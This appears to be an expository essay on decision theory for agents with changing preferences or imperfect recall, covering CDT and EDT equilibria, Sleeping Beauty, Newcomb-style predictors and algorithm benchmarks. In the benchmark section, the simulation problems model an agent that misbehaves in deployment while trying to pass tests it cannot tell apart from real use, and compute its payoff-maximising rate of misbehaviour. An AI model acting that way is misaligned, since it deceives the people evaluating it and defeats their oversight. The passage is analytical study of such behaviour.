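Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, usually improves a policy a little at a time. It assumes that a change that is better for a later stage is also better for the stages before it, but under time inconsistency the change may be worse for an earlier stage. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) therefore presents an algorithm that starts with the last stage and works backward, choosing each stage's rule as a best reply to the rules of its successors. Because a successor has different preferences, the algorithm can't simply reuse the successor's estimate of future value, as an ordinary algorithm would. It keeps extra records so that it can recalculate the estimate using the earlier stage's preferences. When it compares two policies, it also gives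 priority to improvements at later stages, which allows Lesmana and Pun to prove that it ends at a subgame-perfect policy.

Lesmana and Pun apply the method to an investor who wants a high average return with low variance. This goal is time-inconsistent even without discounting, because the investor measures variance around the return they expect at the time, and that expectation changes as results come in. Lesmana and Pun prefer equilibrium plans to precommitment partly because an agent that acts for a person should be able to revise its plan when the environment changes. This is a good reason if the agent never considered the change, but a weaker one otherwise, since a precommitted plan can already include a response to each possible observation.

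Their method needs a last stage. Without one, an equilibrium may have to use memory or chance. Suppose each stage most wants the next stage to do a chore, but would rather do it now than wait longer than that. "Always do the chore" is not an equilibrium, because each stage would leave it to the next, and neither is "never do it", because each stage would then do it at once. An agent that keeps track of time could do the chore at every second stage, but a rule that depends only on the present situation must be random. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* that such a random rule exists for very general forms of discounting, whereas a deterministic one may not. This is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because their policies can depend on the whole history.

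### Investments that no stage will make

The existence of an equilibrium doesn't make it a good one. Suppose an agent has four stages, each of which may pay 3 now for a gain of 4 in the next period. Every stage discounts everything later by one half, however much later it is. A stage that invests therefore expects

−3 + ½ × 4 = −1

and would rather not. This is true whatever the other stages do, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium no stage invests and each gets 0.

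If all four invested, the agent would pay 3 in the first period, net 1 in each of the next three, and receive 4 in the fifth. Counting only present and future payoffs, the stages would value this as follows:

| Stage | Value if all invest | Value if none invests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 + ½ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 + ½ × (1 + 1 + 4) = 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 + ½ × (1 + 4) = 3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 | 0 |

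Another outcome would make all four stages better off, so the equilibrium is Pareto-inefficient. This assumes that the stages are indifferent to past payoffs, but all four would still gain if they gave those payoffs any weight up to that of present ones.

Each stage approves of every later investment but not of its own. Stage 1 loses 1 on its own investment and gains ½ from each later one, because both the cost of 3 and the return of 4 are then in the future. If there were only two stages and both invested, stage 1 would lose 0.5 overall, so it would prefer that neither invest. With three stages it would break even while the others gained, and with four it gains too.

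Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, found the general form of this threshold. In their model, a tree bears one fruit each period, which a person can eat unripe at once, for a utility of c⁻, or ripe in the next period, for a utility of c⁺. The person discounts everything later by β, with β low enough that each stage eats its fruit unripe. Everyone gains from a commitment to wait exactly when the number of periods T satisfies

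T > 2 + (c⁻ − βc⁺) / (β(c⁺ − c⁻))

With c⁻ = 3, c⁺ = 4 and β = ½, the right-hand side is 4, so the tree must last five periods. The last period brings no new fruit, so there are four choices, as in the investment example. If ripe fruit is twice as good as unripe, three periods are enough when β is 0.4, but 11 are needed when β is 0.1. If the tree lives forever, everyone gains for any positive β.

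Only the first stage might object, because it has to wait without having inherited any ripe fruit. Its loss from waiting is the same however long the tree lives, while its gain from its successors' patience grows with their number. If a stage cared only about its own period, it would gain nothing from that patience, and no number of stages would produce agreement.

Caliendo and Findley wanted to settle a dispute about welfare. Economists often judge a time-inconsistent person's choices by the preferences they had at the outset, and critics ask why the first self should rule the others. The question matters less above the threshold, because all the selves prefer the first self's plan to what they would otherwise get. The same reasoning applies when the selves share a cake, even though what one eats is lost to the rest. The threshold for the cake is between four and nine periods when β is between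 0.2 and 0.8, depending on β and on how much the selves care about the past. Even when all the selves prefer the plan to the equilibrium, it may not be every self's favourite. In the investment example, stage 1 would most like to keep its 3 and have the other three stages invest, which is worth 1.5 to it.

### Personal rules and second thoughts

People do sometimes make investments like these without binding themselves. The psychiatrist George Ainslie attributed this to *personal rules*, under which a person treats each choice as a precedent for similar choices later. Someone who skips one morning run may expect to skip the rest, so they weigh the value of the whole series when deciding whether to run today.

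With four stages, such a rule would fail. Stage 4 will not invest whatever has happened before, so stage 3's choice cannot affect later investment and it will not invest either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage. The rule can work if there is no last stage. Suppose the investment problem continues indefinitely, except that after each period there is a 10% chance that the agent shuts down for good and receives nothing more. Suppose also that the rule is to invest until some stage fails to, and never again after that. Each stage then values its own investment at −3 + ½ × 0.9 × 4 = −1.2 and investment by all its successors at 2.7, so it gets 1.5 more by investing than by not investing. The rule holds as long as the chance of continuing after each period is at least 6/7.

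The rule is subgame-perfect because the only threatened punishment is to stop investing, which each stage prefers to do anyway if its choice won't affect its successors. By contrast, stages that share one reward cannot credibly threaten to punish a deviation.

But a stage just after a lapse could reconsider the rule. It gets 0 by following the rule and would get 1.5 by forgiving the lapse and starting the rule afresh. If stages can do this, the lapse goes unpunished. A stage that expects forgiveness keeps its own 3 and still counts on its successors' investments, so it gets 2.7 by lapsing and 1.5 by investing. Narayana Kocherlakota's *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996) proposes a stricter equilibrium concept for problems of this kind, which refines subgame perfection for time-inconsistent agents with no last stage. Nozawa's *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (2015)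 gives a way to compute these equilibria that covers four of Kocherlakota's five examples.

A milder threat can be more robust. Suppose a lapse suspends investment for six periods, after which the rule resumes. A stage expects 1.43 if it lapses and 1.5 if it invests, so it invests. After a lapse, the next stage expects 1.59 if it lets the suspension run and 1.5 if it restarts the rule by investing at once, so it waits. Only a six-period suspension works with these numbers, because five periods would not deter a lapse and the first stage of a seven-period suspension would rather restart. But the stage after a lapse would most like to rest for one period and have its successor restart, which is worth 2.7, and if every stage could rewrite the rule to suit itself, none would invest.

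*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) bases the precedent on people's beliefs about their own willpower, which are harder to revise. In the model, people do not fully remember their past motives and feelings, so they judge their willpower from what they did. A lapse lowers their confidence in it, which makes later restraint less likely. To forgive the lapse, a person would have to disregard evidence about themselves, which is harder than waiving a penalty. *Willpower and Personal Rules* also describes how people who fear setting a precedent may adopt rules so rigid that they become misers or workaholics. The explanation depends on forgetting. An agent with a complete and reliable record of its earlier reasons would have less need to infer its character from its acts, so it would learn less from a lapse.

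Gold proposes a different source of self-control, which works even when there is a last stage. In *team reasoning*, a member of a group asks "What should we do?" and then does their part. If the four stages of the investment problem each reasoned as part of the person who persists through all of them, they would all invest without any threat. This may well describe how people resist temptation, but it is less convincing as an account of what a stage with its own preferences has reason to do. Stage 4 still loses 1 by its own preferences when it invests, and it invests only because it has adopted the whole person's standpoint.

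### Small differences in goals

An agent that edits or retrains itself may end up with goals that differ only slightly from one version to the next. For naive agents, Lattimore and Hutter proved a limit on how much stage 1 loses, by its own weights, when later stages depart from its plan. The loss is at most roughly the sum of the differences between successive stages' weights, so rounding errors in a consistent way of discounting can cause only a small loss.

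But the bound is a sum, so it can be large when there are many stages. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a case that nearly reaches it. Each stage gives the same small weight to every later period up to a fixed date and no weight to its own, so two successive stages disagree about only one period. The agent can start a stream of rewards at any time, and the stream is very slightly better the later it starts. Because a stage doesn't care about its own period, it always leaves its successor to start the stream, and the agent ends up with a reward in only one period instead of in nearly all of them.

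Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example in which a slight conflict has a terrible result with only two players. Two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their part of a joint service, which is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's utility is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 6 + 4 = 10 by choosing 6 instead. At any tied quality above 0, an agent that goes one lower loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives them 2 each and makes the service worthless. With a finer quality scale, a much smaller bonus has the same effect, so this can happen even when the agents' goals are arbitrarily close.

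Conitzer and Oesterheld stated the game for separate agents that choose at the same time. The stages of one agent move in order, and the result changes greatly if the second stage sees what the first one chose. If the first chooses a quality x above 0, the second gets x + 3 by going one lower, x + 2 by matching it, and x by going higher, so it goes one lower. The first stage foresees this, so it expects x − 1 from any choice above 0, and 2 from choosing 0. It therefore chooses 7 and the second chooses 6. Their utilities are 6 and 10, and the service has a quality of 6 instead of 0. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, because no other pair of choices would give the second stage as much as 10. The first stage would still prefer a successor that matched its 7, because it would then get 9. This gives it a reason to keep its successor's goals the same as its own.

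This improvement depends on the second stage knowing what the first one did. If it has no record of the earlier choice, it must guess, and the stages are back in the original game, where 0 is the only equilibrium. Even a good record doesn't always help. In a variation, the service starts at quality 7, and each stage in turn can lower it by one level for a private bonus of 2. Each stage's payoff is the final quality plus any bonus it took. Lowering the quality always raises a stage's own payoff by 1, so every stage does it, even though all can see what their predecessors have done. Two stages end up with 5 + 2 = 7 each, the same as if neither had touched the service. Three stages get 6 each instead of 7. With seven stages, the quality falls to 0 and each stage gets 2.

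## Stages that cannot tell themselves apart

Suppose all stages again share one utility function, but a stage may not remember what earlier stages did, or whether there were any. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*. The extreme case is *absentmindedness*, where two stages in the same run have the same information, so neither can tell which one it is. A policy maps information to acts, so it must give both stages the same act, or the same probabilities over acts if it randomises.

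A program might have imperfect recall even though computers have reliable memory. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give several reasons. Its designers may make it forget private data. It may run on many machines that can't communicate, or as many copies for different users. It may also be tested in a simulation that it can't distinguish from real use. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, add that deliberate forgetting helped the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em, which dropped unimportant details of the past so that they could represent the present in more detail.

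### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. A driver comes to two intersections that look the same, and on reaching the second does not remember passing the first. Exiting at the first pays 0, exiting at the second pays 4, and continuing past both pays 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the expected utility is

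(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the maximum is at p = 2/3, where the policy is worth 4/3.

A single agent that remembers everything never needs to randomise, but the driver does. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, and the driver would abandon either plan on the road. A driver who plans always to continue will pass both intersections, so at each one the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 from continuing. A driver who plans always to exit must be at the first intersection, and would rather continue and exit at the second, which yields 4. Battigalli (1997) contrasts this time inconsistency with Strotz's, because the driver departs from the plan even though the driver's preferences haven't changed.

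A CDT equilibrium is a policy from which no stage gains by changing its present act while all other acts stay as the policy says. To test p = 2/3, the driver first has to work out where they might be. They reach the first intersection for certain and the second with probability p, so they face 1 + p intersections on average. If they weight each position by how often they are in it, then

P(first) = 1/(1 + p) and P(second) = p/(1 + p)

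With p = 2/3, the driver assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection and 2/5 to being at the second. If he continues from the first, he reaches the second, where he expects to follow the policy and get 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.

| | At the first (3/5) | At the second (2/5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit now** | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| **Continue now** | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

At p = 2/3, the driver is indifferent between continuing and exiting, so they gain nothing by departing from the policy. For other values of p, the expected gain from continuing rather than exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). This is positive below 2/3 and negative above it, so p = 2/3 is the only CDT equilibrium, and causal reasoning leads to the best policy.

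The driver expects 1.6 at an intersection but only 4/3 before setting out, even though they knew all along that they would reach one. The expectations differ because a driver at an intersection gives double weight to trips that reach both intersections, and the trip that pays 0 reaches only one. This raises the expected utility of both acts, but the driver can still compare them correctly.

### Two stages that must match

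The driver's problem has only one equilibrium, but a small change in the payoffs can create others. Suppose two stages each choose A or B, and neither can tell which stage it is. The agent gets 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. If each chooses B with probability p, the expected utility is

(1 − p)² + 2p²

A causal reasoner holds the other stage's choice fixed. It expects 1 − p from choosing A and 2p from choosing B, so there are three CDT equilibria:

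| Chance of B | Value of A now | Value of B now | What the agent expects overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first is inefficient, since both stages would prefer the third. The second, p = 1/3, has the lowest expected utility of any policy. A causal reasoner still sees no reason to change it, because the two acts look equally good when it considers changing the act at only one stage.

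A causal reasoner whose policy is always A understands the payoffs and knows that two Bs would be better, but it stays at A because it expects the other stage to choose A, and a lone B would earn nothing. It would also stay at B if it expected B, so CDT allows the good outcome but does nothing to bring it about. Soares and Fallenstein's objection about copies in the prisoner's dilemma applies here, because a lone B cannot occur if both stages run the same deterministic program on the same information.

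An evidential reasoner takes its own choice as evidence of what the other stage does, so it compares two As with two Bs and chooses B. If it can randomise, it looks for the probability q of choosing B that would be best if both stages used it. This is q = 1, so p = 1 is the only equilibrium under EDT. But any q between 0 and 2/3 is worse than always choosing A, so a learner that starts at A and adjusts its policy in small steps can stay there.

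Self-modification does not remove the bad equilibrium either. Suppose a stage can choose B and also rewrite its successor to choose B. If it is the first stage, the agent gets 2. If it is the second, the agent gets 0, because there is no successor to rewrite and the other stage has already chosen A. The two positions are equally likely, so choosing B and making the edit has an expected payoff of 1, the same as choosing A and editing nothing.

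The causal reasoner sometimes gets stuck because changing one act is not enough to improve the outcome. In a longer version of the driver's problem, Tewolde and colleagues have a driver pass three identical intersections. Continuing twice and then exiting gives 6, and every other route gives 0. Always exiting is a CDT equilibrium worth 0, because a driver who continues once expects to exit at the next intersection and still get nothing. A driver who decides by tossing a fair coin at each intersection gets 0.75 on average.

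Evidential reasoning has a similar weakness when stages can tell which one they are. *Imperfect-Recall Games* also contains a version of the matching problem that is like the red and green buttons, where the agent knows which choice it is making but has forgotten the first. The 2024 paper defines an evidential equilibrium by letting the agent change its act everywhere in one situation while its acts in other situations stay fixed. Always choosing A is then an equilibrium again, for the same reason as pressing red twice. It remains one even if choosing B twice is worth a million, so the loss has no upper limit. Giving the stages labels but no memories would therefore bring the inefficient equilibrium back for an evidential agent.

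This failure depends on how much evidence one choice gives about another. The definition assumes that the first-stage choice gives no evidence about the second. An evidential agent that knows the same program makes both choices might well reject this assumption, and it would then choose B in both situations. But the evidence becomes harder to assess as the situations become less alike. In the matching problem without labels, the agent doesn't need to assess this evidence, because both stages necessarily follow the same rule.

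### What a stage should believe about its position

Whether the driver should weight intersections by how often they visit them is controversial. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, and erase her memory in between. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of the awakenings follow heads.

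Tewolde and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, state both rules for any problem. *Generalized thirding* gives each position a probability proportional to how often the agent expects to be in it:

P(position) = P(reaching the position) / expected number of visits to the situation

The situation here is the set of positions that the agent can't tell apart. *Generalized double halving* gives probabilities to complete runs, and counts each run that passes through the situation once, however many times it does so:

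P(run) = P(run occurs) / P(reaching the situation at least once)

The word "double" refers to the view, described in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), that Beauty's confidence in heads stays at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday.

CDT has to be paired with thirding, and EDT with double halving. Calculating all four combinations for the absent-minded driver shows what happens when the pairings are switched. In this calculation, if a trip passes both intersections, the CDT agent that uses halving splits the trip's probability evenly between them.

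| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | p = 0.67, worth 1.333 | p = 0.74, worth 1.316 |
| **Evidential** | p = 0.53, worth 1.275 | p = 0.67, worth 1.333 |

A causal driver considers changing one act at a time, so they need to give extra weight to trips that offer two chances to make the change. An evidential driver already assumes the change happens at both intersections, so if they also weight trips by the number of intersections, they count the same thing twice.

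There is a deeper reason why causal reasoning goes with thirding. Suppose the driver raises p very slightly at both intersections. The change could alter the act at the first intersection or at the second, but the chance that it alters both is negligible. The total effect is therefore the sum of the effects of changing one act at a time, which is what a causal reasoner considers. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* states this as an equation:

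slope of expected utility = expected visits × causal expected utility of the act

The slope is the rate at which expected utility rises with the probability of the act. Raising the driver's probability of continuing, p, lowers the probability of exiting by the same amount. The slope along p is therefore the causal value of continuing minus that of exiting, multiplied by the expected number of visits, 1 + p. This gives (1 + p) × (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) = 4 − 6p, the slope of the original curve.

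A causal reasoner thus responds correctly to small changes in policy but may miss large ones. Tewolde and colleagues proved that the CDT equilibria are exactly the policies where the slope is zero or downward in every permitted direction, which are called Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points. These include the highest point of the curve, but they can also include lower peaks and even the lowest point. In the matching problem, p = 0 is a lower peak and p = 1/3 is the lowest point.

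In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) identified a class of problems, called *additive* games, where this weakness does no harm. In these games, each act contributes its own amount to the total payoff, whatever the agent does at other awakenings, and no act affects what the agent later knows or how often it wakes. A causal reasoner who is a thirder always maximises expected payoff in additive games, whereas a causal halfer sometimes does not. The matching problem is not additive, because the value of B depends on the other choice.

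Conitzer removed the coin toss from the Sleeping Beauty problem to show that bad results need not come from bad beliefs. Beauty wakes on three days, and each time presses Left or Right without remembering the other days. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. She assumes that her choices on the other two days match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her payoff from $200 to $300. If both are Right, pressing Right now raises her payoff from nothing to $100. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have given her $200. Nobody disputes that she should consider each day equally likely.

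The result depends partly on the assumption that the other two choices match. If Beauty can randomise independently each day, pressing Right with a probability of about 0.15 is worth about $221, and this policy is a CDT equilibrium. Always pressing Right is also a CDT equilibrium, but it still pays only $100.

Conitzer also adds a biased coin. Beauty has a 99% chance of playing the game just described and a 1% chance of getting $100 for each press of Left. A Beauty who knows the odds still presses Right and earns $99 on average, while one who has the odds backwards presses Left and earns $201 on average. The second does better only because her mistake keeps her from reasoning as the correct odds would support, so a high payoff is poor evidence that an agent's beliefs are right.

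### Treating a prediction as another stage

A predictor that works by running a copy of the agent creates another stage that cannot tell which one it is. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might then be the copy, whose choice determines whether the opaque box contains the million. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate what follows if the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if it is the copy and loses $1,000 if it is the real agent, so a causal reasoner values it at

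0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both. This assumes that the copy cares about how much money the real agent gets.

An unreliable predictor fits the same model. Suppose it tosses a coin, decides at random whether to fill the box after heads, and runs a copy of the agent after tails. It predicts correctly 75% of the time. The agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A thirder assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the copy, and a halfer assigns 1/4. Either probability is more than enough to make a causal reasoner take one box.

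Cooper and colleagues ask how far this method extends. In one of their examples, Dorothea expects her twin to act roughly as she does, but less decisively. She can model her twin as running three simulations of her, then copying the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. The twin acts twice, so there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, and by thirding she assigns probability only 1/7 to being the real one. When what depends on an agent's policy varies smoothly with that policy, Cooper and colleagues can always find beliefs under which CDT permits the ex ante optimal policy. When it changes in sudden jumps, no reasonable rule for assigning such beliefs works in some cases.

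The result shows that a causal reasoner can follow the best policy, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In Newcomb's problem, the copy's choice and the real agent's choice contribute separately to the payoff, as in an additive game, so taking one box is the only equilibrium. In the matching problem, however, the inefficient equilibrium remains. The beliefs are also easier to accept for some predictors than for others. A program has good reason to suspect that it is a simulation if the predictor runs its code, but much less reason if the predictor used a questionnaire. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything it believes will act exactly as it does, but this is a substantial philosophical assumption.

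### Which equilibria exist and how hard they are to find

The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, which builds on earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, relates a single agent's best policy to the two kinds of equilibrium. Every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium under double halving, and every such equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium under thirding. An optimal policy always exists, so both kinds of equilibrium do too. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* reaches a similar conclusion for agents without memory. UDT, or updateless decision theory, chooses the best whole policy, and SIA is a rule for beliefs about position that here plays the role of thirding.

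Neither implication runs in the other direction, and one example separates all three solutions. An agent has two situations. In one it chooses L, C or R, with probabilities l, c and r, and may face the choice twice. In the other it chooses X or Y, with probabilities x and y. Its expected utility is

5lrx + ry

If the agent always chooses C and X, it gets 0. This is a CDT equilibrium because changing any single act would not help. An evidential reasoner would switch to choosing L and R half the time each, which is worth 5 × ½ × ½ = 1.25. But if the agent always chooses R in the first situation and Y in the second, it gets 1, and even an evidential reasoner would not switch, because changing its choice in only one situation does not help. The best policy requires changing both choices. When an agent never faces the same situation twice in one run, CDT and EDT equilibria coincide, because there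 is no other act of the same kind that its current act could be evidence about.

The best policy is also hard to compute. Expected utility is a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, and any polynomial of this kind can arise from some problem with imperfect recall, so finding the best policy is as hard as maximising polynomials in general. Tewolde and colleagues classify the difficulty of each task for a single agent in their 2024 paper:

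| Task | Extremely small error allowed | Moderately small error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Decide whether any policy reaches a target payoff** | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| **Find an EDT equilibrium** | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| **Find a CDT equilibrium** | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. PLS covers searches that improve a solution step by step until no step helps. CLS covers such searches over continuous quantities, including gradient descent, and most researchers believe it is smaller than PLS. The results for EDT hold when the number of acts in each situation has a fixed limit. Without that limit,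 probably no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a moderately accurate EDT equilibrium.

CDT equilibria are easier to check as well as to find. A causal reasoner only has to compare single acts, but an evidential one must also consider mixtures. In the example with L, C and R, when the agent chooses X, switching from C to L or R alone gains nothing, but switching to a mixture of the two does.

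*Imperfect-Recall Games* ends by asking whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Causal reasoning does make it easier to find some equilibrium, but the agent needs a good one, and the 2023 paper proves that deciding whether any CDT equilibrium reaches a given payoff is NP-hard. An agent with limited computing power would save effort by accepting the first CDT equilibrium it found, but it might end up with A when it could have had B.

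*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) established that a CDT equilibrium still always exists with several agents, but a Nash equilibrium may not. For example, suppose a penalty taker chooses a side before the whistle and again before kicking, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if the two choices match. Against a goalkeeper who guesses at random, the penalty taker would do better to pick one side both times, but the goalkeeper would then pick that side too. If the penalty taker also can't tell the two choices apart, an EDT equilibrium may not exist.

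### How well algorithms do in practice

These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't show how often an ordinary method ends at a poor equilibrium. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 61 problems, the largest with about 23 million nodes in its decision tree. The benchmark has three types of problem. In the simulation problems, a tester deploys an agent only if it behaves well in tests that the agent can't distinguish from real use. In the detection problems, the agent searches a network for suitable people, such as blood donors, but must forget whom it has rejected. The remaining problems are random decision trees.

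In the simplest simulation problem, a deployed agent gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well, but it gets nothing if it misbehaves in a test. The tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and may run a second. If the second test is as likely as the first, the agent's best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which gives an expected payoff of 2.43. Always misbehaving gives only 2, but it is a CDT equilibrium because a single good act could get the agent through one test, but it would then probably fail the next.

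The benchmark compares eight algorithms. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the best policy and stops only when it has proved that no other policy is better. The other seven look for CDT equilibria. Three of them are forms of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the policy in the direction where expected utility rises fastest. These are the basic method, an "optimistic" version that predicts the next slope, and AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes. The other four are forms of *regret matching*, which gives each act a probability proportional to how much better it would have done so far than the policy in use. Before this benchmark, researchers had used regret matching mainly for games between two opponents, such as poker.

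Tewolde and colleagues ran each equilibrium-finding method from 12 random starting policies on each problem and reported the median result. A run ended when it was within 10⁻⁶ of an equilibrium, or after 6,000 steps or four hours (12 hours for three of the largest problems). For each problem, they used the best of four step sizes for basic and optimistic gradient descent, and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad. Regret matching needs no such tuning, so this gave the gradient methods an advantage in the comparison.

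| Algorithm | Matched the best value found | Average rank for value | Converged | Average rank for convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36.1% | 6.25 | 27.9% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 4.99 | 72.1% | 5.08 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 44.3% | 5.28 | 72.1% | 5.84 |
| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 4.16 | 98.4% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching (RM) | 70.5% | 3.93 | 83.6% | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 70.5% | 3.79 | 90.2% | 2.70 |
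| Predictive RM | 73.8% | 3.79 | 78.7% | 4.24 |
| Predictive RM+ | 70.5% | 3.81 | 80.3% | 3.99 |

Gurobi finished only on small problems, with up to about 100,000 nodes for simulation and 20,000 for the other types. The regret-matching methods usually found policies at least as good as those from gradient descent, and often found them faster. One of these methods, RM+, differs from plain regret matching only in resetting negative regrets to zero after each step. On a simulation problem with four million nodes, RM+ took 7 minutes, AMSGrad took 21 and basic gradient descent took 45. All three reached the same value.

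The equilibrium-finding methods did well on the simulation problems, where all seven reached the same value every time and matched the optimum wherever Gurobi could establish it. On random trees, which were not designed to be difficult, they often found slightly worse policies than Gurobi did. Gurobi ran out of time on trees with 24,000, 35,000 and 42,000 nodes, but the policies it had found by then were worth 0.72, 1.00 and 0.69, compared with best median results of 0.68, 0.95 and 0.65 from the other methods.

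Much larger losses are possible. Tewolde and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the agent chooses one probability x and expects

(xᵏ − ε)²/ε

With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the best policy is x = 1, which has a value of 8.1. But the value falls as x increases from 0 to about 0.79, so gradient descent and regret matching both move to x = 0 from any starting point below that. If the starting point is random, they end up with 0.1 instead of 8.1 about 79% of the time. Raising k can make this outcome arbitrarily likely, and lowering ε can make the loss arbitrarily large.

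## Sequences of causal choices that lose money

Stages that share a utility function and remember everything can still do badly if someone predicts their choices, because outcomes then depend on the predictions as well as on what the stages do. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent only misses a gain, and its defenders can blame the predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case that is harder to defend, in which a CDT agent hands over money it was free to keep.

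### The Adversarial Offer

In the *Adversarial Offer*, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 75%. The buyer cares only about his average winnings and has no source of randomness that she can't foresee.

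Write p₁, p₂ and p₀ for the buyer's probabilities that she predicted B1, B2 or no purchase. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, so it contains money with probability p₀ + p₂. For B2 the probability is p₀ + p₁. The two add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. A CDT buyer holds the contents fixed and values that box at

½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more. Buying nothing is worth $0, so he buys. But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw it and left the box empty. On average he gets

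0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT buyer uses this second figure for each box and keeps his dollar. The CDT buyer also accepts it once he has paid, because the purchase is then a past event from which he can infer what the seller probably predicted. He knows before he pays that he will change his mind like this.

The seller only needs to do better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in a box instead of $3. A CDT buyer still expects to gain at least $0.12 from buying one of the boxes, but loses $0.10 on average. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict its choice perfectly.

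The buyer would do better to choose a box by tossing a coin the seller couldn't predict, since her predictions would then be right only half the time. But CDT never requires the buyer to do this, because a random choice between the boxes can't have a higher causal expected utility than the better box. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so a CDT buyer picks a box directly and the seller profits as before.

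### Paying to avoid one's own next choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier stage. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer faces the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She does not try to predict his answer to this offer, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

| Monday | Tuesday | Buyer's average result |
|---|---|---|
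| **Pays** | No sale | −$0.20 |
| **Refuses** | Buys a box | −$0.25 |
| **Refuses** | Buys nothing | $0 |

The buyer knows that he will use CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, so on Monday he can bring about only the first two results, and he pays. He loses money for certain, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of trades that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

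Monday's choice is sensible given what will happen on Tuesday. An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if it knew that it would use CDT on Tuesday, and so would the buyer's wife if she shared his bank account and had to decide for him. The Dutch book is possible because the buyer uses CDT on Tuesday.

Under CDT, the buyer expects on Monday to lose $0.25 from the purchase, but on Tuesday he expects to gain at least $0.50 from it. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, traces such differences to the way CDT treats an agent's own acts. It ignores what a present act is evidence for, but it takes that evidence into account for a future act, as it would for any other event. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier and later stages disagree because the prediction is made between them. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no prediction is made between Monday and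 Tuesday, because the seller made hers on Sunday.

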